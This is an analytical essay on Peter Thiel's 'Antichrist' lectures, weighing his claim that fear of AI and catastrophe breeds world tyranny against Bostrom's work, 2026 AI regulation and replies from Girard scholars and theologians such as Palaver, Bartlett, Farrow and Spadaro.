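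*One Piece*, Eiichiro Oda's Japanese pirate comic, shows life long after such a takeover. A World Government has ruled the seas for eight hundred years and forbids study of the century before it. It orders the execution of the scientist behind its great weapon when he tells the public about technology it has suppressed. Thiel and Wolfe read the government's secret sovereign as the Antichrist and the pirate captain Luffy as Christ. They write that the Christian, asked to choose between Antichrist and Armageddon, says "Neither" and prays for new miracles and new technologies, but they don't say what these would be. They trust Oda, who hasn't finished the story, to find a third way.

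Since then Thiel has attacked more prominent people. *Peter Thiel in Aspen* (Walters, 2026) reports that he said on 30 June 2026 that Pope Leo XIV was inadvertently serving as a "Chinese communist agent" by calling for AI regulation. The Nashville lectures began on 28 September in a hall that admitted no journalists, pens or notebooks, according to *Peter Thiel Draws Hundreds Downtown for 'Antichrist' Lectures* (Motycka). *Peter Thiel says Obama and Pope Leo are exploiting AI fears* (Tuddenham, 2026), citing Politico's recordings, reports that Thiel accused the pope and Barack Obama of using AI's unpopularity to boost their own popularity. He also said that effective altruism had "brainwashed a significant portion of the people working on AI".

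These complaints fit the older argument badly. A politician who opposes AI to win votes isn't necessarily building a world state, and if regulation merely helps China, the result is a stronger rival to the United States. Thiel could join the two ideas by casting China as the would-be world ruler, since he told Cowen that communism was the Antichrist's ideology in the twentieth century. *Peter Thiel is a ROME Guy, No Surprise* (VisuNews, 2026) says that the last two lectures, on 12 and 19 October, were more specific about who the Antichrist might be, but that Thiel seemed to be hedging. Motycka's *Thiel’s 'Antichrist' Never Turns Up* complains that he never presented an Antichrist in some six hours.

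### The argument in five steps

1. Technology has made Armageddon possible. Thiel takes this from Girard, who read the Bible's apocalyptic passages as a prediction of what people will do to one another once they have powerful enough weapons.
2. Fear of Armageddon makes people want a single authority that can prevent it. Thiel's evidence is the campaign for world government after Hiroshima.
3. Such an authority would be total. This was Schmitt's fear, though in the interviews Thiel relies more on Lord Acton's saying that absolute power corrupts absolutely.
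4. It will come promising "peace and safety". The words are from 1 Thessalonians 5:3, and Thiel calls them the Antichrist's slogan.
5. So people who spread the fear help to build the tyranny, whether they mean to or not. Thiel draws this conclusion himself.

The third step also draws on Girard. Thiel told Hoover's interviewer, Peter Robinson, that a world state would be the largest possible crowd and that, according to the Bible, crowds can be expected to go mad. The pedlar in Ada and Bruno's village might have escaped to the next village, but under a world state he would have nowhere to go. Thiel applies the same reasoning to tax. He expects high rates where nobody can move away, "like East Germany with no escape".

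### Why he ranks tyranny above catastrophe

Thiel told Robinson that there was some truth in all the technological fears, and he criticised campaigners for not being apocalyptic enough, since most of them worry about only one danger. But he would put the Antichrist first, "because no one's worried about it". People can discuss Armageddon in polite company, but mentioning the Antichrist makes them stare. He infers that they overlook the danger of a world state because it looks like the solution to everything else. He adds that nobody could reverse a world tyranny, and that in the Bible the Antichrist comes before Armageddon. He told Cowen's audience that a force powerful enough to stop AI could probably destroy the world too.

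The point about neglect is weak. People also ignore remote dangers, and specialists in existential risk have not ignored this one. *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a 2008 volume that the philosopher Nick Bostrom co-edited, includes a chapter by the economist Bryan Caplan on the threat of totalitarian world government. Permanence would be a better reason, but Thiel says the one-world state might fail and let the AI go mad anyway, and the *One Piece* essay says that Oda's World Government cannot last.

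Whether tyranny is a greater danger than AI also depends on what AI can do. Thiel dismisses the prospect of a "godlike intelligence" as transhumanist nonsense and worries about drones. If drones are the worst threat AI poses, a permanent tyranny may well be the greater danger. But if Yudkowsky is right that superhuman AI would kill everyone, tyranny is the lesser danger because people would survive it. Nothing in Girard, Schmitt or Paul can settle whether Thiel or Yudkowsky is right about AI.

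### What Thiel says about the restrainer

Thiel is warier than Schmitt about naming the katechon, or restrainer. He told Cowen that the idea is unstable, that people go wrong when they identify it with an institution, and that he "wouldn't put too much weight on it". He still names candidates, including Metternich, the Austrian statesman who tried to steady Europe after Napoleon, and the good aspects of the Roman Empire. For 1949 to 1989 he chooses anti-communism, which he describes as violent, hard to justify morally and not very Christian, but able to unite millionaires, generals and priests who otherwise had little to say to one another.

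Thiel also thinks that a restrainer may become the Antichrist, because opponents grow alike. In his account, anti-communism could have ended once communism was defeated, but it became the first President Bush's "new world order," an attempt to govern the world. He wonders whether the Antichrist might come to power by posing as the restrainer, as he thinks Thunberg does when she promises to stop climate change. He told Robinson that the United States is a natural candidate for both roles.

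Palaver had made much the same point against Schmitt in the 1990s. Thiel is gentler. He told Cowen that Schmitt got "somewhat entangled with the Nazis" and distanced himself a few years later, although it was the SS that turned on him. If any power strong enough to hold off a world tyranny may become one, calling it a restrainer doesn't tell people whether to support it, and they still have to judge what it does.

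### Bostrom's easy bomb

Thiel's favourite example is Bostrom's paper *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). Bostrom asks what would have happened if physicists had found an easy way to make an atomic bomb, say by passing a current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. In any large population, a few people would like to kill as many others as possible. Police usually catch murderers afterwards, but if one murderer could destroy a city, somebody would have to stop every attempt in advance. A country that refused to do this would endanger all the others. Bostrom concludes that such a world could protect itself only with extremely effective preventive policing and effective global governance. He imagines everyone wearing a device with cameras and microphones, which he gives the deliberately Orwellian name "freedom tag".

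Thiel told Cowen that the paper was about how to stop all the AI risks. He summarized its proposals as a culture in which nobody has heterodox ideas, then global government, policing and control of computing. "That sounds to me at least as scary as the AI," he said.

Thiel is right about the policing and the global governance. But Bostrom's leading cases are weapons and runaway pollution, and his claim is conditional. He says only that nobody should be confident that an easily made bomb isn't coming. The part about heterodox ideas is a distortion. Bostrom considers changing people's motives so that nobody wants to destroy the world, but doubts this would be enough. He also acknowledges that despots could abuse the surveillance he describes.

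Thiel therefore treats Bostrom's account of what people would have to accept to survive a certain kind of invention as a programme. He can still fairly complain that readers who accept the hypothesis may come to find those terms reasonable. But he doesn't say what he would do if somebody did discover the bomb made of glass and metal, and his phrase to Robinson, "some narrow path", doesn't answer that question.

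### How well the steps hold

History only partly supports the idea that fear leads to a single authority. Thiel and Wolfe cite Robert Oppenheimer, who agreed that there could be no permanent peace without world government, and a speech of June 1963 in which John F. Kennedy hoped to abolish arms. So frightened people did ask for something like a world authority, but they didn't get one. Two months after Kennedy's speech, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning most nuclear tests, and they remained separate and hostile powers. Thiel can plausibly answer that their hostility prevented a world state, but Washington and Beijing are also rivals today, and neither would take orders from the other.

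States can coordinate without merging, and Thiel partly concedes this. He accepts trade treaties if people who distrust free trade negotiate them, and he told Cowen's audience that he would like a world of many nations with a transnational layer too weak to control them. Robinson raised Harvard law professor Adrian Vermeule's view that large-scale government is acceptable if it leaves each problem to the smallest unit able to solve it. Thiel replied that once people treat climate or nuclear weapons as absolute, decisions move to the highest level of government.

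Thiel thinks enforcers of AI limits would have to "monitor every keystroke everywhere". For now they wouldn't, because training the strongest models takes enormous data centres, which inspectors can find. In 2023 Yudkowsky proposed an international agreement to halt such training, enforced if necessary by air strikes on data centres used to break it. The proposal is frightening, but it assumes separate states with their own air forces. Thiel's objection will carry more weight if training becomes cheap enough to do on much smaller machines, which inspectors would then have to watch.

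The slogan "peace and safety" is nearly useless for recognising the Antichrist, because almost every government promises both, Thiel admits there is nothing wrong with either, and the verse mentions no ruler or state. Thiel's attitude to peace has also hardened. In 2004 he told the statesman to side with peace in every close case, but in a lecture that Buchanan quotes he worries that dread of a third world war pushes people "towards peace at any price".

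A plainer problem with the conclusion is that a warning can be true whatever politics it encourages. A dam may be cracking even if the mayor uses the engineer's report to seize emergency powers. Thiel's best reply is that he never called the warnings false, and that a true warning may serve a tyrant better than a false one. But he can hardly recommend silence, since he warns audiences about Armageddon himself. Robinson read him Girard's 2009 remark that people talk less about the apocalypse as it becomes more probable, and praised him for trying to wake them. Thiel accepted the praise, though he had said in the same interview that the Antichrist would talk about Armageddon all the time.

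Thiel's argument also leaves out how AI could help a tyrant. He told Cowen that AI may be a centralising technology, and recalled asking why people can't call AI communist if cryptocurrency is libertarian. A government that wanted to watch everybody would need machines to do it, so people who speed up AI may help such a government as much as people who frighten the public.

Palantir makes this awkward for Thiel. According to Buchanan, its systems collect data from cameras and sensors in Ukraine and the Middle East to help soldiers choose targets. Buchanan also quotes Thiel complaining about an "incredible machinery" of tax treaties, financial surveillance and sanctions. Smiley directs the accusation at Thiel himself, pointing out that he has the wealth, influence and technology to help a state watch its citizens. Douthat had asked him much the same thing in 2025, and Thiel said he didn't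 think he was doing that. He could have said that strong rival states prevent a world state and that Palantir strengthens one of them, but that state is the United States, which he considers a candidate for the Antichrist.

Fortune (2026) also accuses Thiel of self-interest, observing that his Antichrist looks exactly like "the people who want to regulate Peter Thiel". Profiting from a belief doesn't make it false, and Thiel was writing about the Antichrist in 2004, long before he had AI regulation to oppose. The charge is most useful as a reason to scrutinize his jump from world tyranny to ordinary regulation, because that is where his theology aligns with his investments.

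### The prediction and events up to December 2026

So far, individual governments have made the rules on AI. California has required large developers to publish safety frameworks since January 2026, and similar laws take effect in New York and Illinois in January 2027. The European Union's AI Act has the widest reach, covering 27 countries. Companies have also slowed down voluntarily. Tuddenham reports that Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, called for a deliberately slower pace in September 2026, and that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk publicly supported the call. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models for eleven days that autumn, and Amodei announced on 30 November that Anthropic would delay its next model by at least six weeks.

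Thiel's best evidence comes from Washington, where the Commerce Department used export controls on 12 June 2026 to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. They returned on 1 July. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) treats the government's new powers as licensing in practice. A state took control of a technology quickly and without a new law, which is roughly what Thiel says he fears. But that state is a single national government competing with China, and its vice-president is JD Vance, whose 2022 Senate campaign Thiel supported with $15 million. Thiel has set no date for a world state, so its absence doesn't refute him, but it does suggest that governments that want control over AI would rather keep it than hand it to a world authority.

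## How Girard scholars and theologians answered Thiel in 2025 and 2026

Thiel draws his argument from Girard, Schmitt and the Bible, so scholars of each can judge how well he reads them. Most of those who answered him in 2025 and 2026 thought he read them badly, though they disagreed with one another about what the texts mean.

Of these scholars, Palaver knows Thiel best. The two still exchange ideas regularly, according to chrismon's *Was glaubt Peter Thiel?*. Through Palaver, Thiel arranged a confidential meeting at the University of Innsbruck on 19 and 20 August 2025. Nikolaus Wandinger, president of the Girard scholars' association, described it for members in *Discussing the Antichrist and Katechon in Innsbruck with Peter Thiel* (2025). According to Falter, as relayed by The Nerd Reich, Thiel paid for the event and brought four lectures of four hours each for about twenty theologians.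 The Nerd Reich, which is critical of Thiel, says that he "flopped".

### Building restrainers or renouncing violence

Palaver had already set out his objection in two articles for the association's bulletin, in August 2024 and February 2025, which an Irish Catholic group republished in October 2025. He distinguishes the sacred, an order that grows out of scapegoating and uses a little violence to prevent more, from the holy, which comes from a God who uses no violence. He places the katechon, or restrainer, with the sacred, and finds it in myths older than Christianity, such as the Egyptian one in which the god Horus binds a dragon. If Girard is right, the Gospels undermined this sacred order by showing that the victim was innocent, so a follower of Girard who looks for new restrainers is trying to restore it.

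Thiel sees some of the danger. He told Douthat that people should not "immanentize the katechon", by which he meant identifying the restrainer too closely with any one thing. He was adapting the political philosopher Eric Voegelin's warning against trying to build heaven on earth. Palaver thinks the adaptation fails because Voegelin wanted to stop people from seizing something that belongs to God, whereas the restrainer is a human arrangement from the start. Palaver would rather Christians stopped treating it as sacred. He follows the Protestant theologian Dietrich Bonhoeffer, who wrote that the restrainer is "not God" and "not without guilt", although God uses it to keep the world from falling apart.

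Anthony Bartlett, a former Catholic priest who draws on Girard, argues in Genealogies of Modernity that if the restrainer is no particular power, it must be something supernatural that passes from one state to the next. People will then be tempted to worship whichever state seems to have it. As an example, Palaver cites the World Russian People's Council, chaired by Patriarch Kirill, which in March 2024 declared the war in Ukraine holy and called Russia a katechon against globalism and a Satanic West. Thiel need not accept this claim, but his account gives him little basis for refuting it, since Russia does oppose a one-world state.

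When Thiel lectured in Paris in 2023, Palaver recalled Girard's advice to go to church. Girard thought that people who refuse to retaliate may do more than any state to delay the worst, so he gave ordinary believers the task that Schmitt gave to empires. In 2004 Thiel had recommended "a truly global pax Americana". Palaver adds that Girard called peace through domination a "falsehood", whether Rome, the Soviet Union or America imposed it.

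Girard also offers Thiel some support, since Palaver grants that Girard did not think people could do without a restrainer. Bruno may end his feud with Ada by leaving her fence posts alone, but his good example seems less likely to stop a stranger who wants to poison the well.

Palaver, too, wants more than good example. The Vienna Festival, which invited him and Thiel to debate in public in 2026, describes him as calling for a "world authority with effective means", which usually include some force. He says he wants nations to give up part of their sovereignty without merging into a centralised world state. Thiel also accepts a weak authority above nations, so the two disagree about how strong it can become before it absorbs the nations under it, and Girard's work doesn't settle that question.

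Experimental Theology finds a sharper difference between Thiel's and Palaver's attitudes to the American right. It argues that Thiel backs politicians such as Vance because Christian nationalists resist globalisation. Palaver thinks a church that makes the state sacred has sided with Dostoevsky's Grand Inquisitor, who tells the returned Christ to leave because he disturbs the established order.

The Vienna debate never took place. *Er sollte Peter Thiel herausfordern* (Geets and Grissemann, 2026), an interview about the missed chance, reports Palaver's view that Thiel's radical individualism is "anthropologically wrong". In mimetic theory, people borrow even their desires from others, so nobody is wholly independent. Thiel could accept this and still want as many ways as possible to escape the crowd.

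### Is Thiel scapegoating his critics?

Readers of Girard will wonder whether Thiel is scapegoating critics of AI when he calls them "legionnaires of the Antichrist". Bartlett thinks Thiel presents Thunberg as the sum of all evil. She has no power to set up a world state, and blaming her for a future tyranny does resemble blaming a pedlar when a well goes bad.

The resemblance is limited. Unlike the pedlar's death, which united a divided village, Thiel's remarks united nobody. *Peter Thiel just gave the public its closest look yet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) explains that the legionnaires in Thiel's account don't know whom they are serving and are more naive than wicked. Criticising people by name isn't scapegoating in itself. If it were, any criticism Girard made of a named person would also count as scapegoating.

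But it is hard to see how the accused could clear themselves. Yudkowsky can offer evidence that AI is dangerous, but on Thiel's theory good evidence only makes him more useful to a tyrant. Sincerity doesn't help him either, because the charge assumes he doesn't know he is helping one. The villagers likewise had no test that the pedlar could pass. Lichtenberg complains that the accusation shuts down debate about regulation. Thiel could reopen it by dropping the label and saying which rules would concentrate too much power.

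First Things' *When Envy Turns Apocalyptic* defends Thiel as a faithful Girardian. It attributes demands to halt AI to envy, arguing that people who feel inferior or vulnerable want to suppress their rivals, and that a world state would suppress all of them at once. It also uses envy to explain one of Thiel's odder claims, that the Antichrist must be a "youthful conqueror" who outdoes Christ, since Christ died at 33. According to the article, such a person would attract imitation and envy on a huge scale.

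Envy probably explains some of the hostility to rich technologists, but not Yudkowsky's fear that AI will kill everyone, himself included. The article also attributes to Girard the view that a global system promising safety is the Antichrist's political form, but Girard's pages on the Antichrist mention no such system. Paolo Benanti, a Franciscan who advises the Vatican on AI, had called Thiel a heretic. The article attributes his criticism to "mimetic anxieties" instead of answering it.

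### Caligula's statue

The first biblical objections concern the restrainer's identity. Palaver thinks Paul did not write the letter that mentions it. In *On Not Counting on the Katechon, Part II*, published in Genealogies of Modernity, Bartlett argues that Paul did write it, but about an emergency that soon passed. In the year 40, the emperor Caligula decided to put a statue of himself as Jupiter in the Temple in Jerusalem and sent 30,000 troops to install it. Petronius, the general in charge, seems to have delayed on purpose until Caligula's guards killed the emperor in 41. In Bartlett's reading, Caligula is the man who seats himself in the temple and declares himself God, and the restrainer is the Roman administration. Paul could not say so openly without seeming to support a coup, and he never mentioned the restrainer again because the danger was over.

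Bartlett's reading would explain why Paul's readers already "know what" the restrainer is. It also requires dating Paul's letters to Thessalonica about ten years earlier than usual. Even if Bartlett is right about Caligula, Thiel could answer that believers have always reused such passages. The description of the man in the temple itself echoes the Book of Daniel, which was about a Greek king two centuries earlier. But anyone who reuses the passage has to show that the new case resembles the old one. On Bartlett's account, a conscientious official held Caligula back by stalling, which does not closely resemble either Schmitt's empires or Thiel's anti-communism.

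The letter also calls its villain the man of lawlessness, while the problem with Thiel's Antichrist, as Bartlett points out, is too much law. Thiel could fairly reply that a tyrant who puts himself above every god recognises no law but his own, however many rules he makes for other people. But that reply doesn't cover a legislature that passes an AI safety law and has to obey the courts.

### A false choice and a missing Christ

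In *Corrupting the Katechon*, a reply written for readers of First Things, Douglas Farrow objects to Thiel's question "Antichrist or Armageddon?" He says that in the Bible the Antichrist brings about Armageddon and perishes in it, so the only possible answer is "both". Thiel knows the order of events, so his question makes better sense as a remark about what frightened people will accept. Read that way, it may be shrewd, but it has no special biblical authority.

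Farrow also thinks that Thiel and Wolfe have given the restrainer's job to the technology entrepreneur, who keeps inventions moving too fast for a world government to catch. He doubts that entrepreneurs are fit for the job, given their taste for surveillance and private cities. He thinks the lust for power is what needs restraining, and that technology can't restrain it. The German theologian Baab similarly says that if anything needs holding back, it is pseudo-theological ideologies like Thiel's.

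Farrow's best question is why Thiel and Wolfe show so little interest in Jesus. Christians are supposed to look forward to Christ's return, but Thiel and Wolfe seem to want the whole sequence of end-time events delayed. Tertullian's prayers for the Roman Empire are a respectable precedent, though Tertullian still looked forward to Christ's return. Massimo Faggioli, a theologian at Trinity College Dublin, told RTÉ that the Antichrist is the figure or power that stops the coming of the kingdom. By that definition, a restrainer who held off the end for too long would start to resemble the Antichrist.

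### Rome, March 2026

Thiel took the lectures to Rome in March 2026 for a four-day, invitation-only event. AP's *Thiel brings Antichrist lectures to Vatican's doorstep, and Catholic institutions back away* reports that every Catholic university initially associated with the event denied official involvement.

In an interview with Le Grand Continent, the Italian Jesuit Antonio Spadaro described the scheme of Thiel's lectures as a rigid table of opposites. He said Thiel puts what he calls "Christian paganism" under the katechon, including the emperor Constantine, the old Latin Mass, sacred violence, dynastic wealth and national conservatism. Thiel puts "hyper-Christianity" under the eschaton, or end of history, with Mother Teresa, liberation theology, non-violence and a church that gives up economic power. Spadaro's own answer to a false peace, which he takes from Paul, is attention to other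 people, and he calls this the opposite of what Thiel and Palantir are doing. Catholic Outlook's *Peter Thiel in Rome* criticizes Thiel for moving these old ideas around like chess pieces.

The table partly follows Girard, who also thought that the Gospels weaken the violent order that keeps the peace. But it puts Mother Teresa on the wrong side, because for Girard someone who renounces retaliation helps to restrain the worst. Thiel might reply that he is describing two temptations and wants a path between them, much as he told the statesman in 2004 to mix violence with peace.

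Benanti attacked Thiel in *L'hérésie américaine* (2026), whose subtitle is the question of whether Thiel should be burned. He called Thiel's whole body of work a sustained "heresy against the liberal consensus". This charge helped Thiel, who could point out that a priest was accusing him of a political heresy, and that popes themselves condemned liberalism for much of the nineteenth century. Spadaro's objection is harder to dismiss because it concerns what Paul taught.

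Some Catholics liked Thiel's lectures. Word on Fire's *Tempering Catholic Integralism with Girardian Realism* (2026) calls them "insightful" for showing how Girard's work reveals the instability of the modern world. It compares Girard with the integralists, Catholics who want to unite religious authority with political power, because both see Christianity as the force that restrains violence.

### A pope who whispered

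In *The Pope and the Antichrist*, published in First Things that summer, Thiel and Wolfe argue that Benedict XVI, pope from 2005 to 2013, believed he was living in the end times and hardly dared to say so until he had resigned.

Thiel and Wolfe start with the book on the medieval theologian Bonaventure that Benedict wrote in 1957, when he was still Joseph Ratzinger. The abbot Joachim of Fiore had prophesied an Antichrist who would become pope, and his followers settled on the year 1260. Thomas Aquinas answered that nobody can determine the time of the end. Bonaventure rejected the date but kept the expectation, and Thiel and Wolfe think Ratzinger sided with him. They also see hints in what he did later. Ratzinger opened a 1988 lecture in New York with Solovyov's Antichrist, who has a doctorate in theology from Tübingen. In 2007 he had a cardinal preach to the Vatican's leaders on the same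 story. In 2015, after he had retired, he wrote to a Slovak politician that the power of the Antichrist was expanding.

The late remarks show that Benedict took the Antichrist seriously, but not that he had Thiel's Antichrist in mind. Thiel and Wolfe quote a 2018 interview in which Benedict said that society was formulating an "anti-Christian creed". His examples were same-sex marriage, abortion and the production of human beings in laboratories. That creed is close to Girard's Antichrist and far from a regulator of AI. In the last example, Benedict was objecting that science has too few limits.

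Thiel and Wolfe also leave out *Caritas in Veritate*, the 2009 encyclical in which Benedict called for "a true world political authority". He wanted it to manage the global economy, bring about disarmament and protect the environment, with the power to enforce its decisions. He added that it must obey the law and respect the role of smaller bodies. One can argue that Benedict overlooked the danger of a world state, but the encyclical makes it hard to argue that he saw the danger and only hinted at it.

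In the essay's boldest claim, Thiel and Wolfe infer that Hans Küng, the Swiss theologian who taught alongside Ratzinger at Tübingen, was the Antichrist Benedict suspected. Küng promoted a "world ethos", a moral code that all religions could share, and held that there could be no peace among nations without peace among religions. Solovyov's Antichrist also promises peace, in a best-selling book that pleases everyone. The philosopher Robert Spaemann, a friend of Benedict's, attacked Küng's project in 1996 in terms much like Solovyov's description of that book, and Ratzinger later referred readers to Spaemann's essay.

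Ratzinger certainly disliked the project. But in September 2005, a few months after becoming pope, he received Küng at his summer residence for a long and friendly talk about the world ethos, among other things, and the Vatican afterwards expressed appreciation for Küng's efforts. Thiel and Wolfe don't mention the meeting. They read Benedict as Strauss read old books, and Liberties' objection to such reading applies here too, because a clever reader who treats silence as a hint can take it to refer to almost anybody.

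In Solovyov's own ending, as Lichtenberg retells it, the Antichrist offers Catholics, Orthodox and Protestants the institutions they have always wanted, and most accept. Then an old monk asks him what he believes about Christ, and he cannot answer. The monk can judge him without knowing his policy on peace. Farrow might well ask Thiel the same question about Christ.

Thiel and Wolfe end the essay by asking who can hope for salvation in "philosophical reticence" when time is short. Thiel had used that phrase in "The Straussian Moment", where he contrasted Strauss's and Girard's views on whether dangerous knowledge can stay hidden. He now sides with Girard. He and Wolfe argue that philosophers could write between the lines because they thought the world was eternal and there would always be another clever student, whereas Christians believe the world will end. Thiel therefore wishes that Pope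 Benedict had spoken plainly to young people who fear climate change, AI and nuclear war, and had taught them about the false peace that comes before the end. This is an odd conclusion to draw from searching Benedict's footnotes, and odder because Thiel gives his own lectures in private.

### Thiel and Leo XIV

Lichtenberg writes that Thiel has extended the argument to the present pope, Leo XIV, but cites only unnamed "recent reporting". In the remarks reported from Aspen and Nashville, Thiel attacks Leo but doesn't call him the Antichrist or a legionnaire. Lichtenberg suggests the label "legionnaire". *The Pope and the Antichrist* doesn't mention Leo. It asks whether Benedict thought his successor, Francis, was the Antichrist, and concludes that Benedict suspected somebody else.

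Leo fits Thiel's theory poorly. A guest on RTÉ explained that Leo compares AI to the industrial revolution and wants people to remain at the centre of it. His worry is about how people will live with the technology and doesn't depend on a fear of Armageddon. He also voices his worry in public, as Thiel wishes Benedict had.
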